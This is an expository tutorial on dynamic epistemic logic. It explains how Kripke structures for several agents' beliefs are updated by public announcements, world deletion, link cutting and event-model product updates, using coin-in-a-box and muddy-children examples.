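# Updating Kripke structures after an action: removing worlds and accessibility links when several agents change their beliefs

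## How a Kripke structure records the beliefs of several agents

A Kripke structure is a graph that records what several agents believe about the world and about one another's beliefs. Its nodes are possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, and its links show which worlds each agent regards as possible. Computer scientists and economists use these graphs to analyse communication protocols and games. Researchers in automated planning use them to find sequences of actions that inform some agents but not others. When someone acts, some worlds and links no longer fit, so planning requires a rule for producing the next graph. Dynamic epistemic logic, the logic of how knowledge and belief change, provides several such rules. The action language mA+, a notation for describing what actions do and who observes them, provides others.

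The idea behind the links comes from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, in 1962 he took "c believes φ" to mean that φ is true in every possible world compatible with what c believes. The graphs belong to modal logic, which Saul Kripke helped found.

### A coin in a closed box

*An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, 2015), which introduced mA+, starts with three agents, A, B and C, in a room with a box that holds a coin. In the simplest version, the coin lies heads up, but none of the agents knows which side is up, and it is common knowledge among them that none of them knows.

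The structure needs only two worlds: h, where the coin lies heads up, and t, where it lies tails up. The only fluent (a basic fact that actions may change) is *heads*, which is true in h and false in t. At h, agent A can rule out neither side, so she has links from h to h and from h to t. She would be equally ignorant at t, so she also has links from t to h and from t to t. B and C each have the same four links, so the graph has 12 links in total.

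In general, a Kripke structure is a triple M = (W, R, V), where W is a set of worlds, R contains a set of links R_a for each agent a, and the valuation V specifies which fluents are true in each world. A pair (u, v) in R_a means that at u, agent a considers v possible. A state (M, s) is a structure with one world s marked as the actual one. If M₁ is the coin structure, the state is (M₁, h). The agents cannot see the mark, which represents the view of an outside observer who knows everything. For this reason, Burigana and Fabiano (2026) call such a state "global" in *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language*, the guideline for the epistemic track of the 2026 planning competition.

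Belief follows from the links by one clause:

(M, s) ⊨ B_a φ if and only if (M, v) ⊨ φ for every v such that (s, v) is in R_a.

The symbol ⊨ means "makes true", and B with a subscript is the belief operator, while plain B is an agent. The clause can be applied repeatedly, so one graph can represent beliefs about beliefs. For example, B_B ¬B_A *heads* means that B believes that A does not believe the coin lies heads up. We evaluate it at h, starting with the innermost part. *Heads* is true at h and false at t. A's links from h reach both worlds, and *heads* is false at t, so B_A *heads* is false at h. It is false at t for the same reason. Hence ¬B_A *heads* is true at both worlds. B's links from h reach only these two worlds, so the whole formula is true at h.

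van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, turn this procedure into an algorithm. It goes through the parts of a formula from the smallest up and labels every world with each part or its negation. The number of steps is at most the length of the formula times the size of the structure, counting worlds and links. That is fast, provided the structure is small, and with n fluents a structure may need 2ⁿ worlds even for a single agent.

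Now delete A's two cross links and leave everything else alone. Call the result M₂.

| Agent | Links in M₁ | Links in M₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | (h, h), (h, t), (t, h), (t, t) | (h, h), (t, t) |
| B | (h, h), (h, t), (t, h), (t, t) | (h, h), (h, t), (t, h), (t, t) |
| C | (h, h), (h, t), (t, h), (t, t) | (h, h), (h, t), (t, h), (t, t) |

At h, A's only link leads back to h, so B_A *heads* is true, and A knows that the coin lies heads up. B's links still reach both worlds, so B believes neither *heads* nor ¬*heads*. At t, A correctly believes that the coin lies tails up, so in both worlds she knows which side is up. The formula B_B (B_A *heads* ∨ B_A ¬*heads*) is therefore true at h, meaning that B believes that A knows which side is up. But B_B B_A *heads* is false at h, because one of B's links leads to t, where A believes that the coin lies tails up.

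The model needs A's loop at t even though she has ruled t out at h, because B's beliefs about her depend on it. Burigana and Fabiano give a larger example. A camera shows one agent every block on a table, but the model still needs her links among the worlds she has excluded, because two other agents do not know how much she sees.

Worlds can differ in their accessibility links as well as in the values of their fluents. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Bob will be late for an interview with Alice and leaves a message asking Carol to warn her. Carol does not get the message in time, but Bob cannot tell whether she did. Representing his uncertainty requires two worlds in which Alice is punctual and Bob is late: one where Alice knows that he is late and one where she does not. Every fluent has the same value in both worlds, and only Alice's links differ.

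### Common belief

Everyone in a group G may believe φ without believing that the others do. Common belief, written C_G φ, requires that everyone in G believes φ, that everyone believes that everyone does, and so on without end. On the graph, this infinite condition becomes a finite check. C_G φ is true at s if φ is true in every world reachable from s by a path of one or more links, where each link may belong to any agent in G.

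In M₁, the statement "no agent knows which side is up" is true at h and at t, and no path leads to any other world, so the statement is common belief. In M₂, it is common belief that A knows which side is up and that B and C do not.

Nested beliefs matter because ordinary messages add them only one level at a time. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues imagine Ann e-mailing Bob a dinner date. Once he has read it, Bob knows the date and knows that Ann knows it, but Ann does not know that he has read the message. His reply tells her, but he is then unsure whether she has read the reply. A telephone call would make the date common knowledge at once. No formula about individual beliefs, however long, can express common knowledge. For any such formula, van Ditmarsch and colleagues construct two chains of worlds that give it the same truth value but differ in what is common knowledge.

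Definitions of common belief differ on whether to count the path of length zero. Baral and colleagues count it, so φ must itself be true before it can be common belief. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues, like Burigana and Fabiano, require at least one link. The two definitions give different results when a whole group is wrong. Suppose the coin lies heads up, but every agent's only link from h leads to t, and every agent has a loop at t. Then all three believe *tails*, believe that all three believe it, and so on. *Tails* is common belief at h if at least one link is required, but not if the path of length zero counts. Requiring at least one link seems better for a notion of belief, since beliefs can be false.

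### When two states hold the same beliefs

Add to M₁ a second tails world t′, and give every agent links between all three worlds. The graph now has 27 links instead of 12, yet no belief has changed. The notion of bisimilar states makes this exact. A bisimulation is a relation between the worlds of two structures such that, whenever it pairs u with v:

- u and v make the same fluents true;
- for every link of an agent from u to some u′, the same agent has a link from v to some v′ that the relation pairs with u′;
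- the same condition holds in the other direction, from v to u.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs their actual worlds. In the example, the relation that pairs h with h, and t with both t and t′, satisfies all three conditions.

Bisimilar states agree on every formula built from fluents, individual belief and common belief. The converse holds for finite structures, so if two states are not bisimilar, some formula is true in one and false in the other. For example, (M₁, h) and (M₂, h) are not bisimilar. In M₁, A has a link from h to a tails world, which nothing in M₂ can match because her only link from h leads to a heads world. The formula B_A *heads* is therefore false at (M₁, h) and true at (M₂, h). Some update operators copy parts of a graph, and a smaller bisimilar graph can replace the result without changing which of these formulas are true. An algorithm can test two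 finite graphs for bisimilarity in polynomial time.

### Knowledge, belief and the shape of the links

Nothing so far prevents an agent from having strange links, or none. Four conditions on R_a rule out particular oddities.

| Links | Condition | What it means for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | (u, u) for every u | Whatever she believes is true |
| Serial | At least one (u, v) for every u | She believes no contradiction |
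| Transitive | (u, v) and (v, w) give (u, w) | If she believes φ, she believes that she believes it |
| Euclidean | (u, v) and (u, w) give (v, w) | If she does not believe φ, she believes that she does not |

Seriality is needed because B_a φ is true at a world when φ holds at every world agent a's links lead to. If she has no links from a world, there are no worlds at which φ must hold, so B_a φ is true there for every φ.

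In the class S5, which logicians use for knowledge, links are reflexive and Euclidean. They are therefore also symmetric, because the Euclidean condition yields (v, u) from (u, v) and the loop (u, u). Symmetry and the Euclidean condition together make them transitive. The links divide the worlds into clusters whose members the agent cannot tell apart. M₁ and M₂ are both S5 structures. KD45, the usual class for belief, requires links to be serial, transitive and Euclidean, but not reflexive. *Reasoning Under the Principle of Maximum Entropy for Modal Logics* (2013) describes the difference for a single agent: in S5 the actual world lies inside the cluster of worlds she considers possible, while in KD45 it may lie outside the cluster and have links into it.

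A third coin structure, M₃, keeps A's and B's links from M₂ and gives C only the links (h, t) and (t, t). At h, C is wrongly sure that the coin lies tails up. Her links are serial, transitive and Euclidean, but she has no loop at h. A knows at h both that the coin lies heads up and that C believes it lies tails up. The two classes differ in whether an agent can be mistaken. In both, an agent's beliefs are consistent and she has complete insight into them.

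That insight is an idealisation, and van Ditmarsch and colleagues regard negative introspection (the Euclidean condition) as the most debatable of the four. Someone who has never heard of Moore's paradox does not know what it is, but she probably does not know that she does not know. The truth clause adds a further idealisation, whatever the links, because it makes agents believe every logical consequence of what they believe. An agent who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar therefore knows the weekday of 26 July 5018.

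Common belief in a group can lack a property that each member's beliefs have. If every agent's links are S5, common belief has the S5 properties too. If they are KD45, common belief is still consistent and keeps positive introspection, but it can lack negative introspection. M₃ shows this for the group of A and C. At h, *tails* is not common belief, because A's loop leads to a heads world. At t, *tails* is common belief. Since C's link runs from h to t, it is not common belief at h that *tails* is not common belief.

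*Common Belief Revisited* (Ågotnes, 2026) identifies the laws that common belief obeys when each agent's beliefs satisfy KD45. It is always common belief that whatever is common belief is true, because every world that a KD45 agent's link reaches has a loop for that agent. A second law depends on the number of agents. With two agents, if paths from a world lead to three worlds, they also lead to some world from which paths reach two of those three. This holds because the three paths have three first steps and there are only two agents, so two of those steps belong to the same agent. With three agents this law fails, and a weaker one about four worlds replaces it. Ågotnes proved that these laws, together with consistency and positive introspection, are complete.

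### Change in the world and change in belief

Suppose that A performs a world-changing action: she turns the coin over inside the box, where nobody can see it, and everyone knows that she is doing so. In M₁, the valuation flips at both worlds and the links stay the same, so nobody learns which side is up. In M₂, A believed *heads* and now correctly believes *tails* without looking again.

Suppose instead that A looks into the box while the others watch. The coin stays as it was, and only the agents' beliefs change, from those in M₁ to those in M₂. Burigana and Fabiano call such an action purely epistemic.

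In the third case, C in M₃ is sure of *tails*, but she looks and sees *heads*. The coin again stays put, but the new information contradicts her belief. She has no link from h to a heads world, so removing links cannot make her believe the truth. The update must restore a possibility she had excluded, which is belief revision. Baral and colleagues set this case aside, and in mA+ as they define it, neither looking nor listening corrects a wrong belief.

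The term "update" has more than one sense in the literature. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, reserve it for changing beliefs to match a world that has changed, and use "revision" for taking in new information about a static world. They argue that the standard postulates for rational revision need drastic changes before they describe update. Friedman and Halpern (1994), in *A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II*, model both operations in one framework and found that Katsuno and Mendelzon's notion of update rests on several strong assumptions that may limit its use. Dynamic epistemic logic uses "update" more broadly, to cover both A turning the coin and A looking at it. The sharp distinction there is between information that contradicts a belief and information that does not.

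An update operator in this broad sense maps a state (M, s) and an action to a successor state (M′, s′). Its definition must specify which worlds remain, which links each agent has among them, which fluents are true in each world, and which world is now actual. When A looked into the box with everyone watching, deleting two links produced the correct successor state.

M₂ is the wrong successor to M₁ if A looks in secret, because B and C should still believe that A is ignorant, but in M₂ they believe that she knows. Their links must lead to a heads world and a tails world in which A keeps all her old links. At the actual world, A's only link must be a link from that world to itself. The actual world must therefore be separate from the heads world that B and C consider possible, even though the coin shows heads in both. The successor needs at least three worlds, while M₁ had two. It is also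 no longer an S5 structure, since B and C are now mistaken about A.

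## A public announcement: deleting worlds or cutting links

A public announcement only removes worlds or links from the structure, whereas A's secret look enlarged it. Suppose a loudspeaker in the room announces "the coin lies heads up", and A, B and C all hear it, trust it and notice one another hearing it. Afterwards no agent has an outdated view of the others, so the successor structure needs no copies of the old worlds.

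To model a public announcement, Plaza's *Logics of Public Communications* (1989) deletes every world where the announced sentence is false. Gerbrandy and Groeneveld's 1997 system keeps all the worlds and cuts links instead, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Technical details of Public Announcement Logic* explains.

The word "announcement" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. Van Ditmarsch (2020) points out in *To Be Announced* that there need be no announcer, and that the information may be something everyone sees, such as a light being on. If an agent A does announce φ, the others also learn that A knows φ, so the update uses the stronger formula B_A φ.

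### The operators on the coin

Let φ be the announced formula and M = (W, R, V) the structure before the announcement. Deletion keeps the φ-worlds and the links between them:

W′ = {u ∈ W : (M, u) ⊨ φ}, R′_a = R_a ∩ (W′ × W′).

Link cutting keeps every world and looks only at where a link ends:

W′ = W, R′_a = {(u, v) ∈ R_a : (M, v) ⊨ φ}.

A link from a world where φ is false to one where it is true therefore survives. A variant of link cutting removes only the links that run between φ-worlds and not-φ-worlds, in either direction:

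W′ = W, R′_a = {(u, v) ∈ R_a : φ has the same truth value at u and v}.

All three leave the fluents unchanged and evaluate φ in the old structure M. In M₁, where the coin lies heads up and nobody knows it, they give these results. The links are the same for A, B and C.

| Operator | After "heads" | After "tails" |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | World h with (h, h). All believe *heads*. | No successor, since h is gone |
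| Link cutting | Worlds h and t with (h, h), (t, h). All believe *heads*. | Worlds h and t with (h, t), (t, t). All believe ¬*heads*. |
| Variant | Worlds h and t with (h, h), (t, t). All believe *heads*. | The same links. All believe *heads*. |

The operators differ in the right-hand column, where the loudspeaker announcement is false. Deletion removes the actual world, which leaves no state in which to evaluate formulas. Logicians usually adopt the convention that "after the announcement of φ, ψ" is true for every ψ whenever φ is false.

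Link cutting does produce a successor, in which all three agents are wrongly sure of tails. In *Expressivity and completeness for public update logics via reduction axioms*, Kooi (2008) describes the effect of an announcement on belief in this way. The agents take the information to be true and may be mistaken.

The variant is an odd model of an announcement, because the agents end up believing *heads* after hearing "tails". It is better suited to modelling how a question is settled in public. If all three agents look into the box together, they learn whether the coin lies heads up, and describing the question as "heads?" or "tails?" gives the same result. Cutting only A's links in the same way turns M₁ into M₂.

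The choice also depends on whether the links stand for knowledge or belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016), deleting worlds keeps reflexive, transitive and Euclidean relations so, and an S5 structure therefore stays S5. Link cutting preserves the last two properties but removes the loop at every not-φ-world, so t has no loops after "heads". The variant keeps S5 structures in S5 because agreeing about φ is an equivalence relation on worlds. The new links are the intersection of this relation with R_a, and the intersection of two equivalence relations is also an equivalence relation.

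None of the three preserves seriality. In M₃, where C is wrongly sure of tails, a true announcement of *heads* removes her only link from h. Avoiding this requires a different kind of operator.

### Why deletion and cutting agree about true announcements

When φ is true at the actual world s, deleting worlds and cutting links produce bisimilar states. The bisimulation pairs each φ-world left after deletion with the same world in the link-cut structure.

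1. Paired worlds make the same fluents true, because neither operator touches the valuation.
2. Take a φ-world u and an agent a. In the deleted structure, a's links from u lead to those v for which (u, v) was in R_a and φ was true at v. In the cut structure, her links from u lead to exactly the same worlds.
3. Each such v is a φ-world, so the relation pairs it with itself. Every link on one side therefore has a match on the other.
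4. Since φ is true at s, the relation pairs s with s.

Link cutting leaves the not-φ-worlds in place, but they make no difference because no link leads to them any more. The argument also covers the variant, because there too a link from a φ-world survives exactly when it leads to a φ-world.

So for true announcements, the choice is a matter of convenience. Deletion gives the smaller graph, although a program that cuts links can discard unreachable worlds afterwards. The formula [del φ]ψ means that ψ is true after deletion with φ, and it counts as true when φ is false. The formula [cut φ]ψ means that ψ is true after link cutting with φ. The two are related by the law [del φ]ψ ↔ (φ → [cut φ]ψ).

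### Three muddy children

Three children have mud on their foreheads. Each sees the other two foreheads but not her own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." He then asks any child who knows whether she is muddy to step forward, and repeats the request until somebody does.

A world is a triple such as mmc, meaning that the first two children are muddy and the third is clean. There are eight worlds, and the actual one is mmm. Each child has links between worlds that differ at most in her own position. Her links therefore divide the eight worlds into four pairs, with four links in each pair, counting loops. That makes 16 links for each child and 48 in total.

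| Event | Worlds deleted | Worlds left | Links left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The children look at one another | none | 8 | 48 |
| The father speaks | ccc | 7 | 39 |
| First request: nobody steps forward | mcc, cmc, ccm | 4 | 18 |
| Second request: nobody steps forward | mmc, mcm, cmm | 1 | 3 |

The father's sentence is false only in ccc, so announcing it deletes that world. The muddy child in mcc sees two clean foreheads, so she now knows she is muddy. The same holds for the muddy child in cmc and in ccm. In the other four worlds, every child is still unsure. When nobody steps forward, the effect is the same as publicly announcing "no child knows whether she is muddy", which deletes the three worlds with one muddy child.

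In mmc, the first child sees one muddy forehead and one clean one. The only other world she considered possible was cmc, which is already gone, so she would know that she is muddy. By the same reasoning, the second child would know that she herself is muddy. No one steps forward at the second request, which rules out mmc and likewise mcm and cmm. Only mmm remains, so all three children step forward at the third request. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two children step forward at the second request, so exactly two are muddy.

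The father's announcement made it common knowledge that at least one child was muddy. Each child already knew this, because she saw two muddy foreheads, and every child knew that every child knew it. But no child knew that every child knew that every child knew it. From mmm, the first child's link leads to cmm, the second child's link leads from there to ccm, and the third child's link leads from there to ccc, where nobody is muddy. Without the announcement, the children would have learned nothing from each other's silence. No child knows her own state in any of the original eight worlds, so "no child knows" is true in all of them and deletes none.

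For the same reason, two announcements in a row can delete more worlds than a single announcement of their conjunction. Suppose the father announces, "At least one of you is muddy, and none of you knows whether she is." Evaluated on the eight worlds, this deletes only ccc and leaves seven. If he announces the two parts one after the other, four worlds remain. A single announcement must be "φ, and after the announcement of φ, ψ" to have the same effect as announcing φ and then ψ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this law as the equivalence of [del φ][del ψ]χ and [del (φ ∧ [del φ]ψ)]χ.

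Plaza's version has the children answer in turn, which changes who learns what. After the father speaks, the first child says that she does not know whether she is muddy, which deletes mcc and leaves six worlds. The second child says the same, which deletes cmc and mmc and leaves ccm, mcm, cmm and mmm. The third child is muddy in all four, so she knows that she is muddy after two answers. In mmm, the other two children still do not know whether they are muddy.

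The outcome depends on the initial structure as well as the announcements. Plaza also treats a puzzle in which someone picks two whole numbers greater than 1 and tells only their sum to Mr. Sum and only their product to Mr. Product. Mr. Product says he does not know the numbers, and Mr. Sum replies that he already knew that. Mr. Product then says he now knows the numbers, and Mr. Sum says he does too. Plaza's program searched pairs up to 100 and found four that fit the conversation: 4 and 13, 4 and 61, 16 and 73, and 64 and 73. In this version, the two men know of no upper limit on the numbers. If both know that the numbers lie between 2 and 99, as in Kooi's version, the only solution is 4 and 13.

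### Reduction axioms

One can also find out what is true after an announcement without building the new graph, by rewriting the formula until it no longer mentions an announcement and then evaluating it in the old graph. The equivalences that justify the rewriting are called reduction axioms. There is one for each way of building the formula that follows the announcement.

| Formula after the announcement | Deletion | Link cutting |
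|---|---|---|
| Fluent p | [del φ]p ↔ (φ → p) | [cut φ]p ↔ p |
| Negation | [del φ]¬ψ ↔ (φ → ¬[del φ]ψ) | [cut φ]¬ψ ↔ ¬[cut φ]ψ |
| Conjunction | [del φ](ψ ∧ χ) ↔ ([del φ]ψ ∧ [del φ]χ) | [cut φ](ψ ∧ χ) ↔ ([cut φ]ψ ∧ [cut φ]χ) |
| Belief | [del φ]B_a ψ ↔ (φ → B_a [del φ]ψ) | [cut φ]B_a ψ ↔ B_a (φ → [cut φ]ψ) |

The last row is the most important. After either update, a's links lead only to worlds where φ was true, so she believes ψ if ψ holds after the update at each of those worlds. For link cutting, the right-hand side needs φ as a condition inside the belief operator to pick out these worlds. For deletion, φ goes in front of the operator because the actual world must survive the update. It isn't needed inside, since [del φ]ψ counts as true wherever φ is false. For the variant, the right-hand side has two cases. If φ is true, a must believe that φ implies that ψ holds after the update, and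 if φ is false, she must believe that ¬φ implies this.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adapted to the coin, shows how to use the axioms. Someone announces that B believes *heads*, and we want to find the conditions under which *heads* is true and A believes it after the announcement.

1. The formula to rewrite is [del B_B *heads*](*heads* ∧ B_A *heads*).
2. The conjunction axiom splits it into [del B_B *heads*]*heads* and [del B_B *heads*]B_A *heads*.
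3. The fluent axiom turns the first part into B_B *heads* → *heads*.
4. The belief axiom turns the second part into B_B *heads* → B_A [del B_B *heads*]*heads*.
5. The fluent axiom, used again inside A's belief, gives B_B *heads* → B_A (B_B *heads* → *heads*).

The result no longer contains an announcement. It means that if B believes *heads*, A comes to believe it exactly when she already believed that B would not be wrong about it. This condition always holds in an S5 structure but can fail in a KD45 structure.

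The axioms move the announcement past one connective or belief operator at a time, until the fluent axiom removes it. Kooi proves in general that this process ends if one starts with the innermost announcement, using a measure of the complexity of the formula that an announcement governs. Every formula with announcements therefore has an equivalent without them, so announcements add no expressive power to the language of individual belief. Adding the reduction axioms and a rule for replacing equivalent formulas to a complete system for belief also gives a complete proof system for the language with announcements.

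The translation depends on the formula, however. Plaza proved that no single scheme with blanks for φ and ψ can define the announcement operator. The fluent axiom shows why. For fluents p and q, [del q]p ↔ (q → p) is valid. Replacing p with B_a q would mean that a believes q after hearing it only if q's truth already implied that she believed it, which is false at h in M₁ when q is *heads*.

Translating a formula into one without announcements can make it much longer. The belief axiom for deletion has φ once on the left and twice on the right, and the copies multiply when φ itself contains announcements. Sometimes this growth is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Lutz with a family of formulas whose length grows in proportion to n, while their shortest equivalents without announcements have at least 2ⁿ symbols. French and colleagues showed the same for S5 structures.

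Even where translation is possible, the order of grouping can affect the length of the result. For three fluents announced in sequence, Plaza gets (p ∧ q) ∧ (p ∧ r) by grouping from the right and the shorter (p ∧ q) ∧ r by grouping from the left. For a given finite structure, it usually makes more sense to update the graph directly, and checking a formula with announcements this way takes polynomial time. Plaza noted that translation needs little memory but may repeat calculations, while storing restricted graphs avoids the repetition but uses more memory. He recommended mixing the two methods.

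The reduction method fails for common belief. After link cutting, every step of a path leads to a world where φ was true, and the ordinary operator C_G cannot restrict paths in this way. Kooi reports that Baltag and colleagues proved that announcements do add expressive power once the language contains common knowledge. A stronger operator, relativised common knowledge, makes the reduction possible again. C_G(φ, ψ) is true when ψ holds at the end of every path of one or more links in which each link leads to a φ-world. The reduction is then: [cut φ]C_G ψ ↔ C_G(φ, [cut φ]ψ).

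### Sentences that become false when announced

Suppose the loudspeaker tells everyone in M₁, "The coin lies heads up, and A does not believe it." The formula is *heads* ∧ ¬B_A *heads*. It is true at h, where A still considers tails possible, and false at t. Deleting t leaves only h, with a loop for each agent. A now believes *heads*, so the announced formula is now false.

In every structure, if p is a fluent and p ∧ ¬B_a p is true when announced, the announcement leaves agent a with links only to worlds where p holds. She then believes p, so the second half of the sentence, ¬B_a p, becomes false. There is no contradiction, because the operator evaluates the sentence before the announcement and the result describes what holds after it. The agents learn that the sentence was true when it was announced.

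Kooi shows how to record this past truth. Before the announcement, one sets an unused fluent at each world to the formula's truth value there. After the announcement, one makes the fluent's value public. Everyone then knows what the formula's truth value was before the announcement, even if it has since changed.

Announcing a sentence can also make it false even when the sentence doesn't state the fact it reveals. In one of Plaza's examples, p is true in world u and false in v and w. The first agent cannot distinguish v from w, and the second cannot distinguish u from v. In u, the first agent can truthfully say, "I know that you do not know whether p." She could not truthfully say this in v or w, because she would consider w possible, and in w the second agent knows that p is false. Her statement therefore deletes v and w. The second agent now knows p, so the statement has become false.

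The muddy children puzzle depends on the same effect. "No child knows whether she is muddy" is still true in mmm after the first silence. The second silence amounts to the same announcement, but this time it makes the sentence false, because all three children then know they are muddy. Ruan (2004), in *Exploring the Update Universe*, notes that there is no point in publicly announcing a plain fact twice, while a sentence about knowledge may need repeating before the structure stops changing. Gerbrandy (1999), in *Bisimulations on Planet Kripke*, uses the difference between learning a sentence and believing it afterwards to explain this puzzle and the surprise exam paradox.

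These cases count against a standard principle of belief revision, the success postulate, under which an agent who accepts new information must believe it afterwards. Van Benthem and Smets (2015) observe in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change* that the postulate can require her to accept a falsehood when the information is about beliefs. The postulate holds for sentences about fluents alone, which always become common belief once everyone has heard them. Plaza's results extend this guarantee to true sentences about knowledge in which no knowledge operator is negated, because deletion removes possibilities and so cannot destroy knowledge of that kind.

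Self-refuting sentences also bear on whether every truth is knowable, a question raised by Fitch's paradox of 1963. If "knowable" means "known after some announcement", then some truths are not knowable. When p is true and agent a does not know it, p ∧ ¬B_a p is also true, but a cannot come to know it through any announcement.

Agents other than A can know that the coin lies heads up and that A does not believe it. If B alone learned this, it would stay true, and B would be right to believe it. But deleting worlds and cutting links change the links of A, B and C alike, so neither can represent a message to B alone.

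## A private message: the product with an event model

Suppose someone whispers to A that the coin lies heads up, and B notices nothing. The example leaves out C because she would have the same links as B throughout. In M₁, neither A nor B knew which side was up. After the whisper, A should believe *heads*, while B's beliefs should stay the same, including her belief that A does not know which side is up.

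Deletion cannot produce this result, just as it could not for A's secret look into the box, because B's beliefs require a separate heads world in which A is still ignorant. The successor model must keep the old structure for B and add a world for what really happened.

Baltag, Moss and Solecki found a general way to update a Kripke structure after an action such as a private message in 1998. Rodenhäuser (2001) explains in *Updating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the method rests on the idea that agents can be uncertain about an action just as they can be about the world. The action therefore gets its own graph, called an event model, and the update multiplies the Kripke structure by this graph.

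### Event models and the product update

An event model is a triple U = (E, Q, pre), where E is a finite set of events, Q contains a set of links Q_a for each agent a, and pre assigns each event a formula called its precondition. A pair (e, f) in Q_a means that when e occurs, agent a considers it possible that f is occurring. As with worlds, a mark indicates the actual event.

The event model for the whisper has two events, m and n. In m, the actual event, A receives the message, and the precondition is *heads*. In n, nothing happens, and the precondition is ⊤, which is always true. A can tell the two events apart, so A's links are (m, m) and (n, n). In either case, B thinks that nothing is happening, so B's links are (m, n) and (n, n).

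The product update of M = (W, R, V) with U is the structure M ⊗ U = (W′, R′, V′), where:

- W′ = {(w, e) : w ∈ W, e ∈ E and (M, w) ⊨ pre(e)};
- R′_a = {((w, e), (v, f)) ∈ W′ × W′ : (w, v) ∈ R_a and (e, f) ∈ Q_a};
- V′ makes the same fluents true at (w, e) as V does at w.

The first clause pairs each world with every event that could occur there. The second clause makes (v, f) possible for agent a at (w, e) if she considered v possible at w and considers f possible when e occurs. The new actual world is the old actual world paired with the actual event, provided that the event's precondition was true in that old world.

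M₁ has two worlds and U has two events, which makes four pairs. The pair (t, m) is removed because *heads* is false at t, so three worlds remain.

| World | A's links lead to | B's links lead to |
|---|---|---|
| (h, m), actual | (h, m) | (h, n), (t, n) |
| (h, n) | (h, n), (t, n) | (h, n), (t, n) |
| (t, n) | (h, n), (t, n) | (h, n), (t, n) |

The last two rows are an exact copy of M₁. At (h, m), A believes *heads*. B's links lead into the copy, so she believes neither *heads* nor ¬*heads*, and she wrongly believes that the same is true of A. A knows that B is wrong about this, because A's only link leads back to (h, m).

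Changing the events and their links gives other kinds of action. In the next table, m has the precondition *heads*, m′ has ¬*heads* and n has ⊤. For every action, A's only links are a loop at each event.

| What happens | Events | B's links | Worlds after updating M₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loudspeaker announces *heads* | m | (m, m) | 1 |
| A looks while B watches | m, m′ | all 4 | 2 |
| Someone whispers *heads* to A | m, n | (m, n), (n, n) | 3 |
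| A may have looked, and B cannot tell | m, m′, n | all 9 | 4 |

The event model for the loudspeaker gives the same result as deletion, and the one for A looking in front of B gives M₂. Burigana and Fabiano call actions like the second one semi-private. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2018) illustrates them with Ayla, who flips a coin and hides the result from Blair.

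The last row adapts an example from *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi, 2026), where Anne may or may not have read a letter. In the paper's version she has not, so the actual event is n. Even so, Bob, who used to believe that Anne did not know the letter's contents, is now unsure whether she does.

### Events that change fluents

So far each pair (w, e) inherits its fluents from w, so events change only beliefs. In 2006 van Benthem, van Eijck and Kooi added fluent changes to event models in *Logics of Communication and Change*. An event model gets a further function, post, which gives a formula for each event and fluent, and the clause for V′ becomes:

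V′(p) = {(w, e) ∈ W′ : (M, w) ⊨ post(e, p)}.

The fluent p is true after e exactly when post(e, p) was true before e. If e does not affect p, post(e, p) is p.

Suppose everyone knows that the coin lies heads up, so the structure is a single world h with a loop for each agent. Agent A secretly turns the coin over. Let f be the event of turning, with precondition ⊤ and post(f, *heads*) = ¬*heads*, and let n again be the event in which nothing happens. A has a loop at each event, and B's links from both events lead to n. The product has two worlds, (h, f) and (h, n). At (h, f), the actual world, the coin lies tails up and A believes so. B's link from there leads to (h, n), where the coin still lies heads up, so she now falsely believes that it lies heads up, although nobody has told her anything.

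All the post formulas are evaluated in the old structure, so two fluents can swap values in one step. In Rodenhäuser's example, the narrator and Bob each hold an envelope from a fortune-teller, and the narrator secretly swaps them. Let p mean that the envelope in the narrator's hands foretells a happy evening, and q that the one in Bob's hands does. The swap is an event e with post(e, p) = q and post(e, q) = p. Bob then opens the envelope he believes is his own and forms a false belief about which message the fortune-teller meant for him. If he had suspected a swap, his links would still reach the actual world.

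An event model needs to list only the fluents that each event changes. Herzig (2018), in *Dynamic epistemic logics*, regards this as an elegant solution to the frame problem, the problem of specifying everything an action does not affect. He knew of no work in dynamic epistemic logic on the related problems of stating all of an action's preconditions and deriving its side effects from general constraints on the world.

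### Repeating the message

Now the whisper comes a second time, and again B notices nothing. The three worlds and two events make six pairs. Only (t, n) with m fails the precondition, so five worlds remain:

- (h, m, m), the actual world, where A received both messages;
- (h, m, n) and (h, n, m), where she received one of them;
- (h, n, n) and (t, n, n), where she received neither.

From (h, m, m), A's only link is a loop, and B's links lead to (h, n, n) and (t, n, n). All links from those two worlds stay within the pair, so the worlds where A received exactly one message are unreachable. The other three worlds have the same links and fluent values as the three worlds after the first whisper, so the two states are bisimilar, and telling A the same thing again has changed nobody's beliefs.

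Each update enlarges the structure because it makes two copies of every heads world and one of the only tails world. N worlds therefore become 2N − 1, as Schlögl, Kuznets and Cignarale point out in *Consistent update synthesis via privatized beliefs* (2026). After n whispers there are 2ⁿ + 1 worlds, so ten whispers produce 1,025. In general, n updates with an event model of |E| events turn |W| worlds into at most |W| × |E|ⁿ. A public announcement has only one event, so it never enlarges a structure.

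Combining the updates in advance does not avoid the growth. Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi define the composition of two event models as an event model whose events are pairs (e, f). The precondition of (e, f) is that e can occur and f can occur after it. Updating once with the composition has the same effect as updating with the two models in turn, but composing n copies of U gives |E|ⁿ events.

Schlögl and colleagues propose a "pointed update" instead. It starts from the actual pair and adds another pair only if a link leads to it from a pair already included. They prove that the result is bisimilar to the full product. For the whisper, the result has three worlds, however many times the message is sent.

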